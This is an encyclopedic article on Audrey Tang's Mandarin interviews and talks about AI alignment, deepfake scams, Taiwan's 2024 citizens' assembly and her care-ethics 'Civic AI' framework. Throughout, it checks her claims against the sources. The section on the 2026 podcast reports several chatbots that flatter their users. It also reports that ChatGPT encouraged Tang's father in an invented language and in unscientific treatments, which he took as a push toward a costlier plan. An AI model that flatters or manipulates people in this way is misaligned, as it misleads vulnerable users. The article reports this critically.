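# Audrey Tang's Mandarin interviews and talks on AI and democracy

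## Who Audrey Tang is and what the Mandarin record contains

Audrey Tang (唐鳳) is a Taiwanese programmer and diplomat who served in Taiwan's cabinet from 2016 to 2024 and became its first Minister of Digital Affairs. Tang, who is nonbinary and accepts any pronoun, is best known abroad for using software to help large numbers of people make decisions together. She has recently spoken often about artificial intelligence, including how to deal with deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person), who should write the rules for AI, and how badly the technology could go wrong. Foreign readers mostly encounter these views in English, but she speaks to Taiwanese audiences in Mandarin. Much of what she has told them is on the SayIt archive (archive.tw), a public transcript site she runs with her brother, Bestian Tang.

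### Offices and career

Tang entered the cabinet on 1 October 2016 as a minister without portfolio (政務委員), a cabinet member who works across ministries without heading one. Her field was digital affairs, and people called her "Digital Minister" years before Taiwan had a digital ministry. In a conversation on archive.tw (2017), a visitor asked which title was correct, and Tang showed a business card with "minister without portfolio" on one side and "Digital Minister" on the other.

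The ministry (數位發展部, literally "Ministry of Digital Development") opened on 27 August 2022. Tang led it from that day until 20 May 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministers since 2022* (2025). On 20 May, the incoming president, Lai Ching-te, appointed Huang Yen-nun to replace her, according to *總統府公報 第7721號* (2024), an issue of the official gazette of Taiwan's Presidential Office.

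Lai then made Tang one of ten ambassadors-at-large (無任所大使) on 7 October 2024, for a term that ends on 19 May 2028. The notice, which Taiwan's Presidential Office printed in *總統府公報 第 7746 號* (2024), does not specify a subject for the post. The titles "Cyber Ambassador" in English and "ambassador-at-large for digital governance" (數位治理無任所大使) in Mandarin come from Tang's website. Chen, Lin and Yeh (2024) reported in *Tai Tzu-ying leads list of new ambassadors-at-large* that the job is honorary and unpaid; a badminton champion and two priests received the same appointment. The date of a remark matters because Tang was a cabinet member about to open a ministry when she gave a radio interview in July 2022, but in 2026 she speaks as an ambassador-at-large and a fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and her remarks do not commit the government.

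Her views on AI owe a lot to two earlier settings. One is free software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In a talk that the Ministry of Digital Affairs later published, Tang said she joined that community in 1994 or 1995, while in junior high school. She left school at 14 and went on to start more than a hundred shared projects for the programming language Perl.

The other is civic technology, where volunteers build public tools without waiting for the state. Tang belongs to g0v (零時政府, "gov-zero"), Taiwan's best-known group of this kind. One of her favourite stories from those years is about the education ministry's dictionary. Dozens of people each downloaded a part of it, claimed fair use, and gave up their own rights in the result, so that if one went to jail the others could carry on. Thousands more then proofread the text. In the transcript on the Ministry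 of Digital Affairs site, Tang argues that giving up all commercial interest made it hard for the education ministry to object.

In March 2014, Sunflower Movement protesters occupied the legislature for three weeks to stop a trade agreement with Beijing. Tang told the BBC in November 2025, in an English interview on archive.tw, that she carried 350 metres of network cable into the building so that people on the street could watch what was happening inside. Protesters talked in groups of about ten and looked for terms that most could accept. Tang later helped move the method online as vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new rules. Its first well-known case was Uber. The software highlighted statements that both taxi drivers and Uber drivers accepted, such as that undercutting the meter was wrong but raising fares at busy times was fine. Most of what Tang now proposes for AI follows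 the same approach of asking many people, looking for where they agree, and treating their disagreement as useful.

### What the transcripts preserve and what they lose

The SayIt archive holds roughly 2,000 files of speeches, interviews and columns going back to 2015, according to archive.tw's *Transcript*, which describes the collection for potential contributors. Unless a page is marked otherwise, the text is under CC0, a copyright waiver, so anyone can copy, translate or adapt it without asking.

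Tang traces the habit to a heart defect. When she was almost five, doctors told her family that she had an even chance of living long enough to have surgery. Each night she recorded what she had learned, first on cassette, then on floppy disk and finally on the internet, in case she did not wake up. She calls this "publish before I perish". She also found that strangers helped more with unfinished drafts than with polished ones.

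Tang routinely announces at the start of a meeting that she will keep a transcript, which participants get about ten days to edit before it goes online. At a government meeting on company rules on 5 January 2018, she said in Mandarin that the transcript would become public after ten working days of revision (translation; Tang, 2018, *「社團法人發起或投資社會創新型閉鎖性公司」審核機制規畫協調會*). She gave the same terms in English in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Martina Larkin*. In the published text she promises to release the transcript "to the comments", but she almost certainly said "commons", and nobody corrected the error during editing.

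Tang became a minister on the condition that records of the meetings she chaired would be published. She said she released even drafting-stage material, which Taiwan's freedom of information law normally lets officials keep confidential. She gives journalists more control over their transcripts. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with TIME*, Tang promised to withhold the transcript until the magazine had published, and invited the reporter to edit it too. In archive.tw's *Interview with Aleenah* (2025), she told another journalist to feel free to "edit out or rephrase" anything. archive.tw's *Conversation with Birgitte Andersen* (2020) includes only Tang's half of the exchange because the other speaker had asked to stay off the record.

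Tang has said that investigative journalists like the transcripts best, since they learn which interested parties were in the room and where an idea came from. Readers can also check a newspaper quotation against the full exchange, or compare versions of a claim she repeats. For example, the figures in her usual account of Taiwan's recovery vary. According to her website, public trust in the government rose during her tenure from single digits to over 70 percent. In the BBC interview, the 9% is President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating in 2014 and the 70% is President Tsai Ing-wen's in 2020. Those are ratings of two politicians from rival parties, and neither measures trust in government. BlockTempo (2024) reported that Tang, at a conference in Taipei, gave the later figure as 60% and called it civic trust. Public confidence may well have recovered, but these numbers do not show by how much,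 let alone that digital consultation was the cause.

During the ten days of editing, a speaker can withdraw a careless remark, soften a sharp one, or ask that something not be published, and the published page doesn't show what changed. Corrections after publication are easier to trace because the files are kept in a version-control system, where outsiders also propose changes. An archive transcript is therefore closer to agreed minutes than to a recording. It is good evidence of what Tang was willing to stand by, but it can't do much to show that she never said something else.

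### The Mandarin record, type by type

The best-documented example is an interview with Tang that National Education Radio broadcast on 17 July 2022. Taiwan FactCheck Center, which worked on the series, published the full text as *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】假訊息與民主政府運作的愛恨情仇* (2022), with a link to the audio. Tang did not publish this transcript, and listeners can check it against the recording.

The full text of a Tang interview in CommonWealth Magazine (天下雜誌), one of Taiwan's leading news magazines, is hard to find publicly, though the magazine's own site may have one. Full texts of her interviews on Taiwanese television are also hard to find. The nearest substitute is a long interview from 2 May 2023, *黃彥霖、張玉音、鄭淑麗訪問唐鳳部長逐字稿*, whose transcript lists three interviewers but no outlet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google, and Tang (2023) remarked that Hinton felt he could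 not keep talking about AI's risks while he was still there (translation). AI risk had therefore come up in her Mandarin interviews more than three years before her September 2026 statement on extinction.

The main Mandarin podcast is one from June 2026 about AI and the ethics of care. Podcasts can be hard to classify because a Mandarin text may not come from a Mandarin conversation. George Washington University's *《東亞熱點》對談* (2020) is a complete Mandarin text of a programme dated 12 February 2020, but an American university made the programme with an American host, and the conversation may well have been in English.

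The same doubt applies to public talks. Tang gave one in August 2026 that bears directly on catastrophic risk. BlockTempo, which organises the Asia Blockchain Summit, reported on a panel at the 2024 summit with Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The American actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt moderated it. The report gives everyone's words in Mandarin but doesn't name the language of the panel, which was probably English.

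The archive's description lists columns among its contents, but a dated Mandarin column is hard to find there. Tang's website has long essays in both languages, such as 協作式免疫系統 ("Collaborative Immune System"), which is about fraud and deepfakes. The site lists them without dates, so they are almost no help in tracing when she formed the views they express.

The original language of an interview needs checking even when the page looks entirely Mandarin. The clearest case is the BBC interview of 27 November 2025, which Tang gave in English. archive.tw's *BBC 專訪* (2025) presents it in fluent Mandarin, with the speakers' names above each turn and no visible note that this is a translation. One small clue is the English abbreviation "MPs" in brackets after 立法委員, the Mandarin term for legislators. A reader who missed that could easily quote the page as Tang's own Mandarin phrasing.

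The archive's design makes the mistake easy. Its software links the two versions of a conversation through a list of paired file names, which has no field for which version came first. The sample pair in the contributors' description joins a Mandarin title to a Spanish one. Titles do not reliably show the original language either. Tang also spoke to the BBC on 2 February 2025, about the ideology that shows through in a chatbot's answers, and the Mandarin page for that conversation has almost the same name: Tang (2025), in *BBC 採訪*. That conversation may have been held in Mandarin, but the page alone does not prove it.

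Even texts that Tang publishes side by side can differ. The English version of her website describes her as "a driving force behind the creation of g0v". The Mandarin version calls her a 核心貢獻者, "core contributor" (translation), a smaller claim that better fits accounts that she joined shortly after the group formed.

### Alignment and Plurality

Tang uses two terms throughout the interviews and talks on AI. The first, alignment (對齊), means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend or value. If someone tells an assistant program to stop the flood of email and it blocks every sender, it has followed the instruction but not done what the person wanted. In everyday Mandarin, 對齊 means lining things up, including text on a page.

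Alignment covers two problems. Engineers have to get a system to follow any intention reliably, and somebody has to decide whose intentions count. Tang mostly objects to how companies handle the second. When the BBC's interviewer asked what she meant by calling AI alignment "fundamentally flawed", she answered, in English, that a few large companies cannot foresee what every community needs and write it into thin rules meant to fit everywhere. She compared this to elections, in which a voter who picks one of eight candidates passes on three bits of information (three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight options) and then waits four years to send any more.

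Her remedy is for communities to steer their own models towards their own norms, an approach she calls Civic AI (仁工智慧). The Mandarin text of her website describes it as alignment "through process rather than command" (translation). She keeps the goal of alignment but wants to change who pursues it and how often they revisit the answer. She oversimplifies the mainstream approach by describing it as one superintelligent system that its makers align once and for all, since AI companies retrain their models and rewrite their guidelines all the time. A harder difficulty is that local control presupposes that engineers can make models follow instructions reliably. A model that quietly disregards its instructions will do so whether a village or a corporation gives them.

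The second term, Plurality (多元宇宙), is Tang and Weyl's programme for technology that helps people cooperate while keeping their differences. It is also the title of the book they published in 2024 with more than 60 contributors, *Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* (《多元宇宙:協作科技與民主的未來》). They placed it in the public domain so that anyone could translate it or turn it into a comic. 多元 is the everyday word for "diverse" and 宇宙 means "universe", so the Mandarin title suggests a multiverse as well as a political ideal.

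The English name has a pun behind it that works only in Mandarin, and best in Taiwan, where 數位 is the word for "digital" (mainland China uses 數字). 數位 is also a polite way to say "several" when counting people, as in 數位朋友, "several friends". A 數位 minister is therefore a digital minister and, loosely, a minister for several people. Tang told the BBC that "digital" in Taiwan "also means 'plural'", a slight stretch of the word's meaning, and that she had been Minister for Plurality from the beginning.

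She wrote that idea into a short poem in 2016, as a job description for her new post. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ambassador Audrey Tang* reproduces it. In the last lines, she answers the phrase "the singularity is near" with the reminder that "the plurality is here". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving by itself. In an undated English passage, Tang writes that under Plurality people understand more, decide together faster and grow closer to one another, while under the Singularity only the connections among a few individuals still matter.

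By 2025 she was making the argument more sharply. She told the BBC that "We, the people" are already the superintelligence everyone has been waiting for, and that pursuing a machine one shows "a lack of imagination". The Mandarin on her website reads 我們全民,才是超級智慧, roughly "it is we, the whole people, who are the superintelligence" (translation). The particle 才 excludes machines more firmly than a literal English rendering would. Her argument is about which future is worth wanting. It doesn't settle whether some company will build the single system anyway, which the 2016 poem didn't address either.

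## Deepfakes, false information and the 2024 citizens' assembly

### The 2022 radio interview

National Education Radio broadcast an interview with Tang on 17 July 2022. In the transcript from Taiwan FactCheck Center, she says she has waived the rights to her likeness, so anyone can use a detailed 3D scan of her to appear in a virtual world as Audrey Tang. She compared herself to Hatsune Miku, the virtual pop singer. The host, Huang Chao-hui (黃兆徽), asked if she worried about what a fake Tang might say. Earlier in the war in Ukraine, a fabricated video had shown President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender.

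Tang replied that people were already faking her. A young acquaintance had put her face over their own in a video, using an ordinary computer and a day or two of processing, and the result was convincing. In the video, the fake Tang told viewers to check before sharing. Tang argued that a technique anyone can use on a phone loses its power to deceive, as Photoshop did. People once trusted whatever looked like newspaper type, until they found they could download the fonts. Once everyone has tried face-swapping, she said, "they won't particularly believe it" (translation).

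Tang recommended countering rumours with 迷因闢謠 (rebuttal by meme), or "humor over rumor" in English. She advised officials to respond quickly to claims that are spreading and ignore those already dying out. She said they should release the relevant data to everyone at the same time, regardless of party or nationality, and let artists turn it into jokes so that the correction spreads faster than the rumour. She compared laughing at a rumour to being vaccinated against passing it on.

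Her most detailed example was from 2021, when rumours spread about the AstraZeneca vaccine and the government tried to stop them growing into rumours about all vaccines. It published live figures on how many people were willing to take each brand, so older people waiting for Moderna could see younger ones choosing AstraZeneca. Tang said this turned a general fear into a rivalry between brands. Her account is plausible, but she gave no figures for how many people changed their minds.

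She also wanted many centres of fact-checking (事實查核多中心) rather than one. In 2017, Facebook users had told her that an official-looking fact-checker would become a judge of speech. She answered that fact-checkers should show every step, like a restaurant with a glass-walled kitchen, so that any reader could repeat the work. She described middle-school pupils checking presidential candidates' words against a transcript during a live debate. Huang, the centre's first chief editor, recalled waiting two months for officials to reply. Tang explained that they were afraid of seeming to favour the centre, partly because of a rumour that she secretly controlled it. The government dealt with this by publishing data such as mask stocks as soon as it collected them.

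Tang was proud of refusing takedowns. Under her "notice and public notice", platforms leave a false post up and attach the correction to it. She compared blocking information to locking down a city, and said Taiwan had got through most of the pandemic without a lockdown. She did mention a counterargument from European academics, that tracing rumours one by one works only while there are few of them, and after that a lockdown may be the only option left. She also said that her future ministry would have no regulatory role, describing it as pressing the accelerator while the National Communications Commission kept the brake.

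### Scam advertisements and the first liability rule

Fraudsters soon ran advertisements on Facebook and YouTube in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, seemed to offer investment advice or free cryptocurrency. In an English talk, Tang recalled that a deepfake of Huang sometimes talked with people who clicked, and that retired engineers, schoolteachers and shopkeepers lost "small fortunes". Many of them had probably heard of deepfakes, which suggests that media literacy was a weaker defence than she had hoped in 2022. The platforms also earned money each time they showed an advertisement. Citing news reports, she said that Facebook's algorithm favoured the scams because scammers paid more per click than small businesses did.

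The government was already acting against online scams in 2023. Lin Yu-chang, then interior minister, told the same radio programme that a fake investment group with 5,000 members makes a profit if 1 percent of them believe it. Taiwan FactCheck Center's Mandarin account of the interview describes a "green channel" for taking scams down within two hours. It also reports that amendments to five laws that May required platforms to verify who was behind online investment advertisements.

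The best record of what Tang said about these scams as minister is in English. In a conversation that appears to date from late 2023, Tang said that a recent amendment made platforms liable if they ignored a warning about a scam advertisement. If the victim lost $1 million, Facebook would owe $1 million. Elsewhere, Tang said platforms had 24 hours to act on a warning. She said Taiwan had not yet fined Facebook because the company was actively detecting and removing scams. About sixteen months earlier, she had praised a policy of taking nothing down, but now she counted removals as a success.

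### How the assembly worked

In an alignment assembly, members of the public deliberate on what they want from AI or from rules about it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs took up the idea in May 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-profit, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*. Workshops in Taipei and Tainan that year contributed to the principles for training TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), a Taiwanese language model. The best-known assembly followed on 23 March 2024.

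Tang tells the story of the 2024 citizens' assembly in Mandarin on her website and again in *A Good Enough Ancestor* (Tang, 2026), in a Mandarin text beside the English of her testimony to a Canadian Senate committee. By her account, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about the scams, and 447 people who mirrored the population met online in groups of about ten. AI combined their ideas, over 85 percent agreed, the legislature passed them, and the advertisements nearly vanished. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' full report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, confirms the size of the meeting but differs from her account on several other points.

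The text message invited people to register for an online assembly on "using AI to promote information reliability" (translation). It did not ask about scams. Someone suspicious of the message forwarded it to Cofacts, one of the crowd fact-checking projects that Tang had praised on the radio, and its wording can still be read there. A volunteer called ETT judged it genuine because it came from 111, the government's number, and linked to a gov.tw address. The link led to a questionnaire, which may have contained the open question that Tang remembers.

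The ministry received 1,760 valid responses, just under 1 percent of the messages sent. In English talks, Tang has described the number of volunteers as both "thousands" and "dozens". On the day, 447 people attended both sessions in 44 groups, 32 for the general public and 12 for people who worked in digital fields. Tang writes on her website that there were 44 rooms, but says 45 in several English talks. The ministry's breakdown supports 44, and 45 may come from rounding the attendance to 450 and dividing by ten.

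Tang calls the 447 participants statistically representative by gender, occupation and place. The organisers selected for gender, age and region, but 88 percent of the participants had at least a college degree. 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, though the ministry had aimed for 54 percent, the national figure for employees. The ministry's weighting corrected for gender, age and region but not for education. People with less schooling and those who rarely work online therefore had little say.

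The groups met on a Stanford University platform with no human facilitators. Software timed speakers, managed the queue and prompted quiet people to talk, which fits Tang's description of the AI as "a glorified chess clock". Each group also chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. The format was a deliberative poll, in which participants rate prepared policy options before and after discussing them, so that organisers can see how informed discussion changes opinions. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics. One was the choice between self-regulation and government supervision, and the other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards.

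Tang describes a more inventive process, in which an idea advanced only after its author had convinced the other nine people in the room. In an English talk, Tang gave three examples:

- Platforms should label every advertisement "probably scam" unless a verified person has signed it digitally.
- If someone loses seven million dollars to an unsigned investment scam, the platform should owe the full seven million.
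- If TikTok ignores the liability rules, Taiwan should slow down the connection to its videos.

Participants may well have suggested all three proposals. According to the ministry's summary, their concerns included how to enforce penalties on foreign companies and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. But the published survey results include no question on any of the three.

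The role of TAIDE is also uncertain. Tang said in English that it combined the proposals from all 44 rooms into one package, but in other talks she credited "a language model" or "small language models". The ministry says the Stanford platform produced live transcripts, and mentions neither TAIDE nor a vote on a package. But Tang told technology companies in April 2024 that the previous year's workshops had helped shape TAIDE, so she may have merged two stages of the programme when retelling it.

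### The companies and the law

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' English transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records that April meeting. Tang asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to label AI output and cite its sources, suspend accounts that persistently deceive people, and add watermarks or signatures to generated media. These three requests are milder than the three proposals she now describes. She said she was "not speaking as a regulator here", though her ministry, which was originally meant only to promote development, had become the regulator for large online advertising platforms that same week.

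The companies mostly described things they were already doing. Google had invisible watermarks and a new disclosure tool for YouTube creators, but its representative could not say when penalties for ignoring the tool would begin. OpenAI attached origin information to its images but admitted that a screenshot would remove it. Meta's representative pointed out that AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful. Tang later summarised the consultation in English as agreement that the public's ideas were feasible, "just expensive".

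The legislature amended the Electronic Signatures Act in May 2024 and passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (詐欺犯罪危害防制條例) in July, after Tang had left office. The anti-fraud act requires platforms to disclose who commissioned and who paid for an advertisement. The draft also required a notice on advertisements that used a deepfake of someone.

"These were not my ministerial ideas", Tang has said of the package in English. "They were people's ideas." But the government had already proposed or adopted some of them. Platforms had to verify investment advertisers from 2023, and by her own account they were already liable for some losses before the assembly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs also held a press conference on amending the signature law on 29 February 2024, three weeks before the public met. The assembly more likely gave an existing programme wider support, and perhaps a push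 to go further, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than writing the law. Tang says she showed legislators that the package was popular whatever their ideology.

### What 85 percent of the assembly agreed to

Participants scored each statement from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted a score of 6 or higher as agreement. The table shows some of the results. The "before" column is calculated by reversing the change that the ministry reported.

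| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should impose large fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that break the standards should stop until reviewed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose their content algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

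Several answers are close to Tang's 85 percent, but none measures support for her package. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports the figure as support for stronger self-regulation by platforms, which is nearly the opposite of making them pay victims. Most participants also gave "primary" responsibility to both the platforms and the government, so they seem to have wanted anyone who could act to do so.

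Most participants already agreed before the discussion. Nearly 90 percent wanted large fines when they arrived, and slightly fewer did when they left. Support for disclosing algorithms changed the most, falling by 27.5 points, which is decent evidence that people were thinking about the options and not just approving everything. Tang adds that the other 15 percent "could live with" the package, but the published survey doesn't measure that. The people who did not agree with a statement included both neutral participants and opponents.

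### Whether the advertisements disappeared

According to Tang's website, impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94 percent by 2025. In her English talks, she has said that impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94 percent within 12 months of the law taking effect, and on another occasion that deepfake impersonation scams fell by that much in 2025, leaving the problem "close to solved". She told the Canadian senators that the fall was "more than 90%". Advertisements and scams can change at different rates, because not every advertisement deceives someone. Tang doesn't say who counted, on which platforms or from what starting point, and official data showing the fall over time are hard to find.

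Official reports on fraud as a whole are less encouraging. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that telecom and online fraud passed 20,000 cases in 2023, a record, and that the outlook was still poor in May 2024. In June 2025, almost a year after the law passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai ordered closer surveillance of escalating financial fraud, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan fines Meta, demands stronger anti-scam measures* (2025). Fake celebrity advertisements could have collapsed while criminals moved to other methods. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, under a later minister, described fraudsters who mass-produce content with AI and keep changing accounts to avoid detection. This makes such a shift plausible, but measuring it would require counts by platform and type of scam, and total losses.

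If the advertisements did fall by something like 94 percent, enforcement is the most likely cause. The Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two advertisements that did not properly disclose who was behind them (*有關Meta所營Facebook平臺涉及廣告資訊揭露不全 數位發展部依法裁處*, 2025). Tang puts the total fines at almost NT$20 million and says that they changed Facebook's behaviour. That is a small sum for Meta, so the threat of paying victims' losses may have mattered more. Checking advertisers' identities probably helped too. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers, according to internal documents that Horwitz described for Reuters in *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Verification would probably have reduced fraud there. A government could impose any of these rules without holding an assembly.

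### Removal orders and the case against censorship

Tang presents the law as proof that a country can fight deepfakes without censorship. The Mandarin text on her website calls it regulation of actors and behaviour, not 內容審查, "content censorship" (translation). The English text beside it uses the milder "content moderation". The distinction between regulating behaviour and censoring content works for a signature rule, because a platform can check whether a verified person has signed an advertisement without judging its content.

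It works less well for the rest of the law. In August 2025, the ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million for responding inadequately to an order to remove a false advertisement, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$2.5 million over delayed fake ads removal* (2025). Somebody had to decide that the advertisement was false before ordering its removal. Slowing down a whole service is arguably blunter still, since it affects every lawful video as well as the scams.

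One reasonable defence is that fraud is a crime in any medium, and an official can usually find out whether Jensen Huang endorsed an investment by asking him, without judging anyone's politics. Tang also separated deception from harm at the April meeting, where she suggested that a deepfake she had made of herself and signed might be harmless. So the law can target paid impersonation without restricting opinion, which is compatible with what she said about rumours in 2022. But her flat statement in English that "we did not do any content-level censorship" is true only if censorship excludes the compulsory removal of fraudulent advertisements.

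### Persuasive AI as the greater danger

In an English interview, Tang said that over-reliance on persuasive AI in politics, and addiction to it, worried her slightly more than deepfakes, though she warned that it was early to say. She argued that people can defend themselves against deepfakes if they know about them, but that a charming virtual candidate who talks to a voter all day is hard to tell apart from normal campaigning.

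Tang has also explained what changed technically. False information used to need a large audience, which made it visible, but a language model can hold a different conversation with each person and still reach as many people as a viral video. That would weaken most of the remedies she described on the radio, because fact-checkers cannot attach a public correction to a private chat they never see. Signatures would not help much either, because a chatbot can have a valid signature, disclose that it is a machine and still persuade someone.

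## The June 2026 podcast on AI and the ethics of care

On 24 June 2026, Tang recorded a podcast in which she gave her fullest account in Mandarin of the values AI should serve. James Huang (黃亮崢), chief innovation officer of the technology magazine Business Next (數位時代), interviewed her for Digital Keywords (數位關鍵字), and the magazine released the episode in early July. They discussed Civic AI, which Tang is developing with Caroline Green at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Tang and Green had already discussed it in English in the institute's *6-Pack of Care* (2025), and they launched it at Oxford in March 2026, according to RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026). Huang thought the interview might be Tang's first long conversation about the work for a Mandarin-speaking audience.

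### The pun in 仁工智慧

The usual Taiwanese term for AI, 人工智慧, means "human-made intelligence". Tang replaces 人 (person) with 仁 (benevolence), the central virtue of Confucian ethics. Both characters are pronounced *rén*, so Huang had to explain the spelling to his listeners. The new character, he said, adds a heart that cares for others. BusinessNext's Mandarin summary of the episode, *數位關鍵字247.人工智慧變「仁工智慧」！唐鳳用關懷六力馴服失控的 AI* (2026), describes the alternative as an AI that is 為富不仁, an idiom for being rich and heartless. The idiom contains the same 仁, making a second pun that is lost in the archive's English version ("serve the rich without conscience").

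The English name "Civic AI" omits the benevolence (仁) in the Mandarin name, and refers to who should steer the technology instead of how it should treat people. When Huang asked whether to translate 仁 as "mercy", Tang preferred "Civic Care". She added that the character combines "person" with "two" (二), which she takes to mean two people meeting as equals, so that intelligence exists between people and not "inside one skull" (translation). The emphasis on equality is modern, since classical Confucian texts tie 仁 to ranked relationships such as child and parent.

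### Why Tang rejects maximising a score

Tang's main example is the recommendation engine. Social media companies programmed their software to maximise engagement. The software increased polarisation, which nobody had asked for, because people who are arguing keep coming back. She compared this to asking an AI for the best food and getting salty, greasy meals that people can't stop eating, at less than one percent of the cost of a three-star restaurant.

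Tang said engineers who correct one measure at a time will never catch up. As an example, she said some companies tried measuring how much users insulted each other, and the software then showed people only opinions they already held, which reduced visible fighting but left society more divided.

She connected this to three schools of ethics. Consequentialism judges an action by its results, and she described the superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined around 2014 as consequentialism taken to its extreme. Deontology judges an action by rules and duties, and she put Anthropic's written "constitution" for its Claude models in that tradition. She chose care ethics, which starts from particular relationships and asks whether they are going well. A Mandarin question-and-answer text on Civic AI from 13 March 2026, on archive.tw, goes further and calls a universal scoring function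 "in substance a kind of theology" (translation).

Tang wants "good enough" rather than a maximum. In English, Tang has explained this as making a model good enough for some communities, which can then tune it to improve relations among their members. In the approach described on the project's site, Civic AI, each community sets a threshold and treats reaching it as the goal, because chasing a higher score would bring back the original problem. This is a sensible answer to runaway optimisation, but a threshold still requires somebody to choose what to measure.

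### Joan Tronto and the six capacities

Joan Tronto is an American political theorist who argues that care is a public matter as well as a family one. According to Tang, Tronto defines care as everything people do so that their way of life can continue. Tang told Huang that Mandarin speakers already know the idea as 惻隱之心, the distress people feel at someone else's suffering. Tang looked for a Western equivalent because she could hardly tell foreign AI researchers to start with the *Classic of Filial Piety*.

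The first four capacities in the 6-Pack of Care (關懷六力) are Tronto's tests of good care, and they form a loop. The fifth, solidarity, comes from her later idea of "caring with". Tang has said in English that she and her colleagues added the sixth because the original philosophy does not cover the technical question of where an AI runs.

Attentiveness (覺察力) means noticing what people need, including what they need from one another. Tang imagined four relatives planning a holiday, each with a private chatbot. Each chatbot flatters its user, so the relatives settle on four different destinations, each sure of their own choice. In a group chat, she said, ChatGPT instead nudges everyone towards the same trip. Attentiveness is the capacity she worries about least, because models learn mediation from the online discussions in their training data.

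Responsibility (負責力) means that somebody takes on the need and can't say later that they only followed orders or incentives. Her first example was the scam advertisements and the 2024 assembly. Her source for the 94 percent fall was figures for January to December 2025 that the Ministry of Digital Affairs gave Reuters. Her other accounts omit this source. Her second example was a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a representative group of roughly 1,000 Americans said what principles a model should follow. Some used wheelchairs or knew people who did, and according to Tang, their input is why Claude 3 had an instruction not to assume that everyone walks on two legs.

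Competence (勝任力) is the ability to do the job in a way that others can check. Tang's example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users add corrections to posts. A note becomes prominent only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and anyone can inspect the algorithm. She also wants models to keep reasoning in human language, even though a private code would be more efficient.

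Responsiveness (回應力) concerns how quickly people can correct a mistake. Tang wants a correction to change the AI's next reply. A thumbs-down button instead sends one bit of information to a company, which combines it with everyone else's and may release a better model months later.

Tang used mobile phone numbers as an example of solidarity (團結力). Customers once had to give up their number to change carrier, so companies spent money luring new customers and had little reason to improve coverage. Once customers could keep their numbers, carriers had to compete on signal. Tang wants people to be able to move their social media accounts, and eventually their AI assistants, in the same way. She mentioned a Taiwanese petition for "digital migration freedom", which had 3,662 signatures that day, and a Utah law that takes effect in July 2027.

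Symbiosis (共生力) means having many small models that each belong to a place or culture, and a program that chooses among them for each task. Tang calls such a model a *kami*, after the Japanese spirits that each look after one river or forest. Her example was Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI in which a model with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) assigns work to other models.

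### How a family or community would steer a small model

Tang said that a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can run Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and that most people would notice little difference from a commercial chatbot in everyday use. People who run a model locally can also adjust it. Tang runs the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on her laptop, and it sometimes repeats official propaganda on sensitive topics. To adjust it, she gives it 100 examples of questions it should answer with certainty and 100, including Taiwan's sovereignty, where it should mention that people disagree.

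She calls the next step directional steering. In the usual form of this technique, software finds the difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets of examples, then shifts the activity in that direction as the model writes. Tang said this takes about a minute. She also fixes the random seed, the number that determines the model's chance choices, so that the same question always gets the same answer and she can tell whether her change worked. Cloud companies rarely offer this, she said, because they save money by running about a thousand people's requests together on one chip.

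A government could use the same method to make a model more confident in the government's propaganda. Local control changes who makes that choice, which helps only if the new decision-makers are better.

Her longest example is about her father, a retired journalist. Early in 2026 he was unwell and began talking to ChatGPT after midnight. According to Tang, it encouraged a language that nobody else could follow and suggested treatments with no scientific basis. After a few days he asked who was benefiting, and decided that the purpose was to move him from a monthly fee of 600 to 6,000 (presumably Taiwan dollars).

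With her parents' consent, Tang set up OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, on an otherwise empty Mac mini. She put the Civic AI framework in the file that describes the agent's character. Her mother decided that the agent's purpose in each conversation should be to make Tang's father less dependent on screens and help him repair his relationships with people. When the agent got something wrong, the family corrected it within a minute. Tang said her father was noticeably calmer after two or three months.

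Tang doesn't name the model or describe any reply that the family objected to. She also doesn't say who decided that a reply was bad, what they changed, or how they checked that the change hadn't made something else worse. Her father had already seen through the old chatbot before the new one arrived, and his family was paying him close attention, so he might have recovered anyway. The story is therefore weak evidence that the agent made him better, though it is good evidence that a family can set an agent a different purpose.

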